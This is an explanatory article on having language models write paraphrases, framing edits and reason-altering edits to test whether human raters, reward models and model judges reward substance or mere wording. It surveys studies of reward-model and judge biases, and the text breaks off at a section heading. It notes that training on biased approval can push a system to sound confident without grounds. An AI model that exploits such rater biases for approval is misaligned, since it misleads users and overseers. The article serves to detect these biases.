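# Using Language Models to Write Counterfactual Response Variants for Testing Rater Approval

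## What the test asks and why language models write the variants

Counterfactual response variants are altered versions of an AI system's response that researchers write to find out why the response was approved. A high score may come from the response's facts and inferences, its confident tone or its tidy layout. If a tester changes one of these, keeps the rest the same and scores the response again, a change in the score suggests that the changed feature affected it. Researchers increasingly use a language model, called the *generator*, to write the variants, and this choice causes much of the method's difficulty.

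Approval matters because developers train AI systems on it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. First, people compare two responses to the same prompt, or score a single one. A separate model then learns to predict their judgements. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to maximise the predicted scores of its responses. Whatever influenced people's judgements therefore also shapes the final system. If people tended to give confident-sounding answers higher scores than less confident ones containing the same facts, training would push the system towards sounding confident whether or not it had grounds to. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a content-moderation model that ends up encoding its annotators' sensitivity to wording instead of a stable public standard.

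A rater can be a person, a reward model or a model judge. A *reward model* learns to predict people's judgements; it takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) note in *RATE* that developers use reward models during training, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to evaluate finished systems, although it is often unclear what a given reward model rewards. A *model judge* is a language model prompted to score responses or choose between them. In one common arrangement, which *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses as a baseline, a model produces two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the winner, and the pair goes into the training data without any person having compared the two. Such judges increasingly stand in for human evaluators, so a judge's bias towards certain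 phrasings can spread as far as a person's.

### Two edits and four outcomes

The tester makes two edits to the same response. One changes the wording but keeps every reason, and the other changes one reason but keeps the wording. A *reason* here is any content that properly bears on whether the response deserves approval, such as a fact, an inference or a caveat.

A hypothetical example shows how small the edits can be. A householder asks whether to repair or replace a faulty boiler but does not mention the cost of the repair.

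| Version | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original response | "I would replace the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, and the repair costs £900." | |
| Faithful paraphrase | "A new boiler is what I would choose. Yours is ten years old, it will probably fail, and repairing it costs £900." | The wording |
| Framing edit | "Definitely replace the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, and the repair costs £900." | The tone, which is more confident |
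| Reason-altering edit | "I would replace the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, and the repair costs £90." | One reason, the cost; the advice stands |
| Failed paraphrase | "A new boiler is what I would choose. Yours is ten years old, it will fail, and repairing it costs £900." | The wording and, by mistake, a reason: a likelihood has become a certainty |

A rater who judges by the reasons should approve of the first three versions about equally. Approval should fall for the £90 version, because a cheap repair is a much weaker reason to buy a new boiler. The tester commits to this prediction before anyone rates the versions. The table includes the failed paraphrase as a warning. If a rater prefers it to the original, a tester who mistook it for a faithful paraphrase will wrongly conclude that the rater was swayed by wording rather than by a stronger claim.

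If approval holds steady under the paraphrase but falls when the cost drops to £90, that suggests it depends on the reasons, or at least on this one. If approval changes under both edits, the rater has taken the cost into account but is also influenced by phrasing, and how worrying that is depends on the relative size of the two changes. If approval changes with the paraphrase but not at £90, the scores are a poor basis for training, because the rater has responded to the choice of words and ignored a tenfold change in the main cost.

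The remaining possibility, that the rater's score changes under neither edit, is the easiest to misread. A rater who likes any advice to buy a new boiler would produce this result, as would one who stops reading after the first sentence or one who scores everything at the top of the scale. So would a careful rater who thinks the boiler's age decides the matter whatever the repair costs. A paraphrase test alone would make all of them look steady. The result shows that this rewording did not change the rater's score, but it doesn't show what would.

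The test needs both edits. A paraphrase alone cannot separate a discerning rater from an indifferent one, and if the test used only a reason-altering edit, it would pass a rater who reacts just as strongly to a change of tone.

Two qualifications apply to all four readings. First, raters are not perfectly consistent even when nothing changes, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they audited two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. *Framing sensitivity* therefore counts changes in approval under paraphrases and framing edits only when they exceed a rater's ordinary inconsistency, and *reason sensitivity* counts changes under reason-altering edits only when they go in the predicted direction. One response proves very little, so the pattern has to hold over many. Second, wording can deserve some approval of its own. A clear explanation is better than a muddled one with the same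 content, and raters should be able to tell them apart. A fair paraphrase therefore has to be about as clear as the original, or the tester will mistake a reasonable preference for clarity for bias.

### Where the pairs come from

The paraphrase half of the test is older than language models. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman offered people a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a certain result, and the other had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that everybody would. Some participants read that the certain programme would save 200 people, and others that it would let 400 die, which is the same outcome. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 72% chose the certain programme in the first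 wording and 22% in the second. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries during the pandemic, shows a smaller gap in the same direction, with 66.2% choosing the certain programme when the question was worded in terms of lives saved and 36.5% when it was worded in terms of deaths.

Even in this famous pair, the sentence about 200 people saved leaves out the other 400, and the participant has to infer that they die. Somebody has to judge whether two wordings are equivalent, and this gets harder as the texts grow longer.

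The other half of the test comes from research on text classifiers, programs that sort texts under labels such as "positive review". A classifier can score well by relying on features that merely accompany the right label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, looked for such shortcuts by hiring people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. Each rewritten review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and the editors were to make only necessary changes. One classifier trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, when guessing would get about half right. It had plainly learned something besides the reviewer's opinion, and Kaushik and colleagues point to mentions of a film's genre as one such feature.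 Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked researchers to make small, meaningful changes to their own test data that usually alter the right answer. Models performed worse on the changed examples across ten datasets, by up to 25% in some cases.

The closest precedent for the two-edit test is *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which combines both kinds of edit and borrows the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering. Its *invariance tests* make a change that should not affect a model's output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. Its *directional expectation tests* make a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. One commercial sentiment analyser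 failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. Neither kind of test requires knowing the tweet's correct label, because only the relation between the two outputs matters. The same holds for approval, which is useful because nobody knows what score the boiler advice merits.

To test approval this way, a tester needs pairs of responses that differ in a single respect. Developers already have large collections of response pairs with a winner marked in each, but those pairs seldom meet this requirement. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, each pair is two replies to the same Reddit post, which may have nothing else in common. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the share of distinct tokens (words and pieces of words) in a pair that appear in both responses. The average was about 18% for pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely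 used dataset with responses from various models, and about 39% for pairs of responses from the same model.

When the winner and loser differ in so many ways, the choice between them reveals little about any one difference. Reber and colleagues describe how this misleads a tester who wants to know whether a reward model favours positive sentiment and compares its average scores for positive and negative responses. If the negative responses also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the comparison measures those too, and it can show a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences the tester has thought to list. The popular datasets also lack the repeated items and reworded versions that a test of wording needs, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose two less widely used ones for their audit.

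Writing the pairs by hand is feasible but slow. The editors whom Kaushik and colleagues hired took about five minutes per film review, even though the researchers had removed the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the task manageable. Workers on the study were paid $10,778.14 in total. At five minutes each, three variants of a thousand responses would take 250 hours to write, not counting the time to check them. In the boiler example, the editor only has to delete a zero to turn £900 into £90. But in a response of several hundred words, the cost may reappear in a total, in a comparison with the price of a new boiler and in the closing advice, and the editor has to find every instance and keep the whole response coherent.

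Human editors also have habits. When Kaushik and colleagues had two people edit the same review, the places the two changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, and by less in longer reviews. *AutoCAD* (2022) cites evidence that a lack of variety in annotators' edits can strengthen the shortcuts the edits were meant to expose, or create new ones. Hand-written variants are therefore not a gold standard, though a careful editor at least knows which edit they intended.

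Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built the first general-purpose alternative, *Polyjuice*, by further training GPT-2, an early language model, on some 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can also choose one of eight control codes, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete", and blank out the words to replace. From "It is great for kids", Polyjuice produced "It is not great for kids" but also "It is great for no one", a version that human editors tend to miss. Producing training data and test sets this way took around 70% less effort than writing them by hand. People still had to label the results, because the generator does not guarantee how an edit will affect the right answer.

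However, the eight codes for editing single sentences are poorly suited to testing approval, because none of them means "sound more confident and keep every reason". Adding a new kind of edit is also hard. *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that a generator of this type learns from example pairs, which don't exist for many tasks. To train one to reword boiler advice, a tester would first have to write many reworded examples.

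Later language models removed that obstacle because they follow instructions in ordinary language. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It contrasts Polyjuice's fixed codes with its own method of prompting a large language model for counterfactuals aimed at a suspected shortcut. Reber and colleagues apply the approach to whole responses, with instructions such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else." The tester doesn't need example pairs, and can reword an instruction that is too vague and run it again. The same model can write the paraphrase, the framing edit and the £90 version of the boiler advice, each from its own instruction.

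## How a language model is made to write the variants

A language model's writing will be just as fluent when the instruction is careless, but the variant will be useless. Most of the tester's work therefore goes into deciding exactly what to ask for and keeping track of the variants the model produces.

### From a source response to a recorded edit

The tester first chooses a source response that contains what the test will change. For example, a test that changes the cost of a boiler repair needs a response that mentions the cost. The tester then names the feature or reason to change as narrowly as possible ("the cost of the repair" rather than "the argument") and writes an instruction. The language model receives the instruction and the response, usually with the user's question, and returns a variant.

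A language model cannot always make the requested change with a small local edit. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instructs the generator to return "null" when it can't. Without that option, the generator may replace half the sentences in the response.

Finally, the tester records the original, the variant, the exact instruction, the generator and its settings, the intended change and the predicted effect on approval. Without this record, a reader can't tell which of the variant's differences from the original the tester asked for.

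The instruction needs the most care. Here are four for the boiler response, each with a plausible result.

| Instruction | Variant | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Make this response more confident." | "Definitely replace the boiler. It is ten years old and will fail, and the repair costs £900." | The tone and the likelihood of failure |
| "Make the recommendation sound more confident. Keep the boiler's age, the likelihood of failure and the cost as they are." | "Definitely replace the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, and the repair costs £900." | The tone |
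| "Make the repair cheap." | "I would repair the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, but the repair costs only £90." | The cost and the advice |
| "Change the repair cost to £90 and leave every other word as it is." | "I would replace the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, and the repair costs £90." | The cost |

All four variants follow their instructions. "Will fail" is more confident than "likely to fail", and a sensible writer who made the repair cheap might well recommend it. But if approval rises for the version with "will fail", the tester can't tell whether the rater liked the tone or the stronger claim. If approval changes for the version that recommends a £90 repair, the cause could be the price or the new advice.

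Reber and colleagues describe the same problem with helpfulness. The instruction "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" leaves the meaning of "helpful" open, and adding "providing additional relevant information or clarification" narrows it down. They think some ambiguity is unavoidable because helpfulness, complexity and sentiment have no single agreed meaning. In practice, they generate some rewrites, read them, make the instruction more specific and try again. A tester who works this way should finish adjusting the instruction before scoring anything, because otherwise it is too easy to keep rewording it until the rater looks biased.

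### Ways of producing a pair

The simplest design is a *direct rewrite*, in which the model is told to change the target and nothing else, and the variant is then compared with the original. It is inexpensive and easy to understand, and it often works. But changing nothing else can make the text incoherent. In one film review that Reber and colleagues used, the reviewer says he gave the film a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness, and then calls it the worst movie. When they asked for positive sentiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the 2 in place. The review now contradicts itself, and a rater might mark it down for that rather than for its sentiment.

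GPT-4o also made unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues therefore *rewrite in both directions*. The generator turns a positive review into a negative one, then turns that negative version back into a positive one. The tester compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both texts have passed through the generator and, ideally, have had the same unrequested changes.

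This design suits features with two opposite states, which is how Reber and colleagues treat sentiment and helpfulness. It suits reasons less well. For example, if the generator makes the boiler repair cheap and then expensive again, the new price may be £700 or £2,000. The tester would have to supply the original figure for the second rewrite.

Rewriting twice doubles the number of requests, but the expense is small. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60, or about a quarter of a cent per review, to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, through a bulk service that charged $1.25 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output. Kaushik and colleagues reported that human editors took five minutes per edit, a rate at which the same 50,000 rewrites would take more than 4,000 hours. Models and prices have changed since Reber and colleagues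 did their rewrites, and the $60 doesn't include the labour of reading the results.

Direct rewrites and rewrites in both directions only test features that the tester already suspects. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) test a wider range of features by editing every response along a fixed list of 15 attributes. Some of these, such as correctness and informativeness, mostly concern content. Assertiveness and verbosity are closer to wording, and several others, including helpfulness, clarity and sensitivity, mix the two.

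Jiang and colleagues start with two responses to the same prompt and a reward model that scores one higher than the other. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in both responses. A second prompt then asks for an edit centred on those words that makes the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring response better. This yields 15 variants of each response. The reward model scores them all, and the tester notes which edits reverse the original ranking. Jiang and colleagues call those edits "counterfactuals" and the rest "semifactuals".

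They illustrate this with a student who asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The preferred reply tells the student to revise bonding types and practise with a friend, while the rejected one vaguely suggests reading a book. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" makes the preferred reply less helpful and lowers its score, but the score stays above the rejected reply's. Replacing "practise with a friend" with "copy from a friend" makes it more harmful, and its score falls below the rejected reply's.

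The direction of the edits strongly affects how often they reverse a preference. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with Polyjuice (the earlier generator with fixed codes) and with asking GPT-4o for 15 random changes. They counted the comparisons in which at least one edit to each response reversed the preference. Their method succeeded for 80% of comparisons in a dataset about helpfulness and 69% in one about harmlessness, while neither alternative exceeded 26% in any dataset. Random changes seldom turned a losing response into a winner. But with responses of about 800 words, their method's success rate fell to 33%.

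Reversing a preference is a reasonable aim when explaining a reward model's choice, but it is a poor test of whether an edit is precise. The instruction "Make this less correct" could change the boiler's age, the repair cost or the advice itself, and a record labelled only "correctness" would not show which had changed. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" likewise makes the exam advice vaguer by removing content. Jiang and colleagues drew up the list partly from earlier studies and partly by asking language models. It limits what a test can discover, but it is convenient because the same variants can go to several raters. Jiang and colleagues gave one set to three reward models, so any difference in the results came from the reward models and not from the edits.

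He and colleagues look at how two responses differ instead of using the list. In their system, RewardExplainer, a specially trained model proposes features that might explain why a reward model gave one response a higher score. The generator then adds the feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. If the proposal is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

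Before any editing, a language model checks whether the two responses differ in the feature, labeling it as present or absent in each and quoting up to five short phrases as evidence. He and colleagues discard features that both responses share. The generator then edits around the quoted phrases, with instructions not to correct mistakes, add facts or improve the response in general.

One example begins with the question "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. When the generator put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scored response, the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. When it moved the direct answer out of the opening of the higher-scored response, the score fell from 7.062 to 5.750.

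Agreement between the two edits is stronger evidence than either alone, because the surrounding text is different each time. For one reward model, 65% of the features from a version of RewardExplainer raised the score when the generator added them, 59% lowered it when the generator removed them, and only 48% did both. So about a quarter of the features that raised the score when added did not lower it when removed, even though He and colleagues counted any change in the right direction, however small.

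The quoted phrases also seem to help. He and colleagues asked two model judges to rate edits on 50 response pairs from 1 to 10 for changing the target feature and preserving the rest. When the task was to remove a feature, edits guided by quoted phrases averaged 9.3 and 9.2, against 8.0 and 8.4 for direct rewrites. There was little difference when the task was to add one. The comparison somewhat favors the guided method, which had already discarded the features that both responses shared. One judge was also the same model that had written the edits, but the other judge preferred the guided edits too.

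High marks don't guarantee that an edit changes only what it was meant to change. In one example, the lower-scored answer is "FM system", and the generator was supposed to add a mention of the source. It returned "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrects the singular to the plural. In another, the generator was supposed to invite the user to say what kind of wave they meant. It replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this invitation. The score rose by about 2.5 points, but some of the increase may come from removing the irrelevant question. Removing a similar invitation from the higher-scored response lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

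In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) build a new response instead of editing an existing one, using a search guided by the reward model's scores. A language model trained to write good responses proposes several likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of them, and the search keeps the token that gives the lowest score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. This repeats until the response is complete. The result should be a good response that the reward model wrongly scores low. To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a model trained on reversed preferences and keep the token that gives the highest score.

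Reward models learn to score finished responses, so their scores for fragments are only a rough guide, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. The search still found good responses with undeservedly low scores more effectively than random changes or editing by attribute did. The methods were roughly comparable at finding bad responses with high scores.

The search can't cleanly test whether a rater responds to wording or to reasons, though. It produces a new answer to the boiler question, perhaps with different facts in a different order, and there is no near-identical original to compare it with. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that it finds failures but not their causes. It also needs a rater that will score an unfinished response many times, which is practical with a reward model but not with people. Its best use here is probably to find suspicious responses, which a tester can then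 paraphrase and edit in the usual way.

### An editor that changes one reason

None of these designs is made specifically for turning £900 into £90, but a method from medicine comes closer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) study models that write out their reasoning about a medical image and answer a question about the image. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, they alter one clinical detail in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. They built their editor for a medical model's explanations, not for testing approval, but it is similarly meant to change one detail that matters and leave the rest alone.

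The generator, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question and the reasoning, and must alter a single relevant detail so that anyone who went by the new text alone would answer differently. It should otherwise keep the sentences, their order and their length the same. GPT-4o-mini returns the edited text as part of a structured record. Adapted to the boiler example, the record would look roughly like this.

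| Field | In the medical editor | In a boiler test |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | The full reasoning with one detail changed | "I would replace the boiler. It is ten years old and likely to fail, and the repair costs £90." |
| Kind of detail | Left or right side, presence or absence, severity, size, location, density, diagnosis, or other | Cost |
| Original and new values | The detail before and after the edit | £900 and £90 |
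| Number of changes | Must be 1 | 1 |
| Implied answer | What a reader would answer from the edited reasoning alone | Approval should fall |
| Genuine change | Whether the edit contradicts the original or merely rewords it | Yes |
| Plausibility | A score for clinical plausibility | Whether £90 is a believable price |

The implied answer is the most valuable field because it turns the edit into a prediction. It also exposes edits that miss their purpose. The prompt demanded a detail that would change the answer, but on yes-or-no and similar questions, about 10% of the edits to one medical model's reasoning and about 25% of those to the other's implied the answer that the model had already given. Bhowal and colleagues left those edits out of their main results. The field would be even more useful in a test of approval, because a score can move either way and a rater who prefers the £90 version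 has failed. The tester should probably fill it in, however, because if the generator both makes the edit and predicts its effect, its output also sets the standard for what ought to matter.

Recording the kind of detail changed in each edit lets researchers compare results by kind. When one of the models, LLaVA-Med, received the edited reasoning as evidence, its answer matched the edit in 42.4% of cases where the editor had changed the presence or absence of a finding, but in only 3.4% of cases where the editor had swapped left and right. There were only 29 such swaps, but an overall average would have hidden this weakness. A reward model might similarly respond to a changed price but not to a changed date.

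The limit of one change is weakly enforced because GPT-4o-mini counts its own changes. The template in its prompt already lists "1" as the number of changes and "true" for whether the change is genuine, so a generator could leave both entries as they are whatever it had done to the text. Comparing the two texts directly would be safer.

The editor makes one direct comparison between the two versions, based on their words. It computes the Jaccard ratio, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either. The ratio is 1 when both versions use the same set of words and 0 when they share none. The editor accepts an edit only if the ratio is below 0.75, a limit Bhowal and colleagues included to catch text that comes back almost unchanged.

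That rule conflicts with the instruction to keep everything else identical. The original boiler response has 17 distinct words. The £90 version keeps 16 of them and adds one, so the two versions share 16 of 18 distinct words, a ratio of 0.89, and the editor would reject the edit the tester wants. Swapping a single word can pass only when the text has six distinct words or fewer. If an edit fails, the editor tries again, up to three attempts in all, and then keeps the candidate least like the original, which favours the variant with the most rewording.

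Some of the edits that Bhowal and colleagues kept must have exceeded the limit, because the ratio averaged 0.76 for edits to LLaVA-Med's reasoning and 0.86 for edits to MedGemma's. A test of approval should set a minimum overlap instead of a maximum. The tester could require a high overlap and check separately that the new value has replaced the old one everywhere.

How a variant is presented to the rater also matters. When Bhowal and colleagues gave LLaVA-Med the same edited text under different labels, the text changed 38.0% of the model's answers under the label "Evidence" but only 18.4% under "Your own earlier finding". A tester should therefore present the original and its variants in the same way, with no hint about who wrote them or which are edited.

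### Why a paraphrase needs its own instruction

Bhowal and colleagues use a separate request to GPT-4o-mini to write their paraphrases. The generator must reword the text without changing any fact, whereas for a reason-altering edit it must change a fact without rewording anything else. A single instruction to do both would produce variants in which the wording and a reason change together, so nobody could tell which change the rater had responded to.

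The two requests also need different information and settings. The prompt for a reason-altering edit includes the question, because whether a detail matters depends on what the user asked. The paraphrase prompt contains only the reasoning. Bhowal and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0.8 for the edits so that repeated attempts would differ. They lowered it to 0.5 for the paraphrases because variation there could change the facts.

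When the medical models received the variants as evidence, paraphrases changed 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, while reason-altering edits changed 36.3% and 55.9%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the paraphrases kept every fact. A small change in the evidence can leave a yes-or-no answer the same but might still change a reward model's score.

The paraphrase prompt requires every clinical fact to stay the same and lists seven kinds, from the side of the body to the diagnosis, but the list does not include certainty. In one of LLaVA-Med's explanations, the outline of the heart "appears to be enlarged". A paraphrase stating that it *is* enlarged would preserve everything on the list but make a stronger claim. An instruction for paraphrasing the boiler advice should therefore name the likelihood of failure along with the age, the cost and the recommendation.

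Framing edits need a third instruction that names the new tone and lists the facts to keep, because a change of style can easily add a new claim. He and colleagues restyle the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy" in six ways to illustrate features that might win a higher score without improving the substance. A more assertive version says "You should expect", which is a fair framing edit. Another version, meant to sound more credible by expressing uncertainty precisely, adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to the estimate. The user had supplied an expected accuracy and a range of variation, but no level of confidence. A rater who prefers the version with the confidence figure may be responding to the new claim, so a tester should count the edit as a change to the reasons rather than to the style.

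## Turning changes in approval into a measurement

Suppose a rater gives the original boiler advice 7 out of 10, the faithful paraphrase 6 and the £90 version 4. The cost seems to matter more to this rater than the wording. But the same rater might have given the original a 6 on another day, so the paraphrase may have made no difference. The tester needs a measure that allows for this variation and combines the results for hundreds of responses.

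### The two formulas

For each response, let O be the rater's score for the original and O′ the score for the same text on a second, independent rating. Let P be the score for a paraphrase or framing edit, and E the score for a reason-altering edit. Averaging over all the responses gives:

> Framing sensitivity = average of |P − O| − average of |O′ − O|
>
> Reason sensitivity = average of d × (E − O)

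The vertical bars give the size of a change without its sign, so a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 both count as 2. The value of d is +1 if the tester expects the edit to raise approval and −1 if the tester expects it to lower approval. The tester expects the £90 edit to lower approval, so a fall from 7 to 4 adds 3 to the total, while a rise from 7 to 8 subtracts 1.

The same formulas work for choices. The rater compares every version of a response with the same rival answer, and the score is 1 if the rater picks the response, 0 if the rater picks the rival and ½ for a tie. If there are no ties, |P − O| is 1 when the choice changes and 0 when it doesn't. Framing sensitivity is the share of choices that change after rewording minus the share that change when the rater repeats the same comparison. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) call this difference the excess flip rate in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*.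 They measured it for model judges that label an AI agent's behaviour safe or unsafe, but they reworded the policy the judge applies, not the text it judges.

The rater can also choose between two versions of the same response. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, count a win for the version with the feature as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average above 0.5 means the judge favours the feature. For reward models, they average the difference in score between the two versions. Direct comparison can detect slight preferences, but it doesn't show whether a preference is strong enough to change the outcome when either version is compared with a different answer.

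Reward models have no common scale, so a change of 3 points may be large for one and trivial for another. Dividing both sensitivities by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for ordinary responses makes them roughly comparable across reward models.

### Changes that cancel

Framing sensitivity uses the size of each score change and ignores its sign, because there is no correct direction for a paraphrase to move the score. Suppose rewording raises the score by 2 points for 100 responses and lowers it by 2 points for another 100. Every score has moved by 2 points, but the signed average is zero, the same as for a rater who ignored wording.

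The signed average is still worth reporting, especially for framing edits, because training will pass on a consistent preference, such as one for a confident tone. Scattered changes mostly add noise. But the average depends on which prompts the tester includes. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to requests for how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

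The sizes of changes have the opposite weakness, because random variation doesn't cancel out when they are averaged. A rater whose scores vary will show an average size above zero even on identical text, so the formula subtracts the change seen on repeats. The result can then be too low. Suppose a rater's scores are normally distributed around a settled value with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each paraphrase moves that value by 1 point. The formula gives a framing sensitivity of only about 0.27.

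Squaring the changes avoids this. In the same example, the average squared change is 2 for repeats and 3 for paraphrases, and the difference of 1 is exactly the square of the true shift. This works as long as the rater is equally variable on both texts. But squaring gives extra weight to a few large changes, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### A prediction for every edit to a reason

Some edits to a reason should not change approval. Suppose the generator replaces the boiler's age with a statement that the manufacturer no longer makes parts for it. That is a different reason to buy a new boiler but arguably just as good, so the predicted change in approval is zero. A tester who counted any change as reason sensitivity would give a rater credit for being erratic. The tester should leave this edit out of the average and check separately that it changes approval no more than a paraphrase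 does.

Unless researchers record a prediction in advance, they can easily explain a change in approval in either direction. If the £90 version scored higher, someone would suggest that raters like to hear about a cheap repair.

Weng and colleagues predicted that replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one would turn "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. Across four small model judges, the switch changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in that direction, so the judges were evidently responding to the policy. But rewrites that human annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical reruns. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess.

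### Comparing an edit with harmless rewording

Even a change in approval that exceeds the rater's ordinary inconsistency may have little to do with the feature the tester edited. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Compared to What?* about counterfactual prompting, in which researchers change one feature of a prompt to see whether a language model's answer changes. Editing the feature also changes the prompt's text, and language models react to many textual changes that shouldn't matter. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the effect of each edit with that of a harmless rewording of the same prompt.

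Their main example uses 919 patient descriptions, each with a multiple-choice diagnosis question to which the patient's gender was irrelevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was well within what chance would produce. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after rewording, a small difference that chance explains less easily.

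The amount of rewording affects how often a model changes its answers. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, a smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore asked the paraphrasing model to alter about the same share of tokens as the edit under test, and compared the results using several statistics.

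| Statistic | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of answers that change | Misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same |
| Mutual information and phi coefficient | How closely the answers after the edit follow the answers before it | Break down when nearly all the answers are the same |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | The sum of P × log(P/Q) over the possible answers, where P is an answer's probability before the edit and Q its probability after | Needs the model's probabilities and ignores direction |
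| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two sets of probabilities from their midpoint | The same |
| Regression coefficient | The average signed shift towards one answer, with opposite edits coded +1 and −1 | Needs a feature with two opposite directions |

The test for the two divergences subtracts the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit for each prompt, then checks whether the average difference is above zero. In simulations, the divergences detected real effects far more often than the flip rate, mutual information or phi did. A drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 counts towards a divergence but leaves the flip rate unchanged.

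Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a medical study which reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than clinicians. They ran 120 tests on two Llama models, using edits that swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain phrases or added expressive language. Only five tests showed a clearly larger effect than rewording, all for expressive language on the smaller model. The method can detect a strong effect. When the models were asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

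They also compared the edits with repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeats, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of rewording. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference. Still, using only the repeat baseline would probably have produced many false discoveries.

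A null result here is weaker evidence than it may look. Rewording and the gender swap might change answers by the same amount, even if rewording pushes them in all directions and the gender swap pushes them all the same way. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from male to female consistently moved the models towards "nurse". The regression coefficient showed this shift clearly, but for the larger model the gender swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than that of rewording.

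Their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of prompts about decisions such as whether to approve a request, compared only the size of effects, so it could have missed a consistent bias. None of 14 changes to a person's race, gender or age had a larger effect than rewording, even though some shifted the model's answers substantially in one direction on average.

### What carries over to raters

Yang and colleagues tested language models that answer prompts and did not test raters. The most similar rater is a model judge, which is also a language model reading a prompt, in this case one that contains the response. A reward model gives a score instead of answer probabilities, but the score also reflects small changes, so the tester can compare scores directly. People don't provide probabilities and may remember the first version they saw, so studies with people need their own designs.

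The main difference is that Yang and colleagues use paraphrases to subtract the reaction to rewording, while a tester of approval wants to measure that reaction. The tester therefore needs two baselines. Repeated ratings of identical text show how much of the reaction to a paraphrase is ordinary inconsistency, and paraphrases show how much of the reaction to a reason-altering edit could come from the change in wording alone.

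A reward model normally computes its score the same way each time, so its repeat baseline should be close to zero. A model judge's repeat baseline may be higher, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the test set.

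Matching the size of the edits applies here too. Changing £900 to £90 alters one word, so a fair comparison is a paraphrase that also alters one word, such as changing "the repair costs £900" to "the repair is £900". A complete rewrite might move the score more than the price change does simply because it alters more of the text.

A faulty paraphrase, such as the one that turned a likely boiler failure into a certain one, can inflate framing sensitivity. It can also raise the baseline for the reason-altering edits, making their effect look smaller. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many paraphrases are faulty.

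### One feature, many wordings

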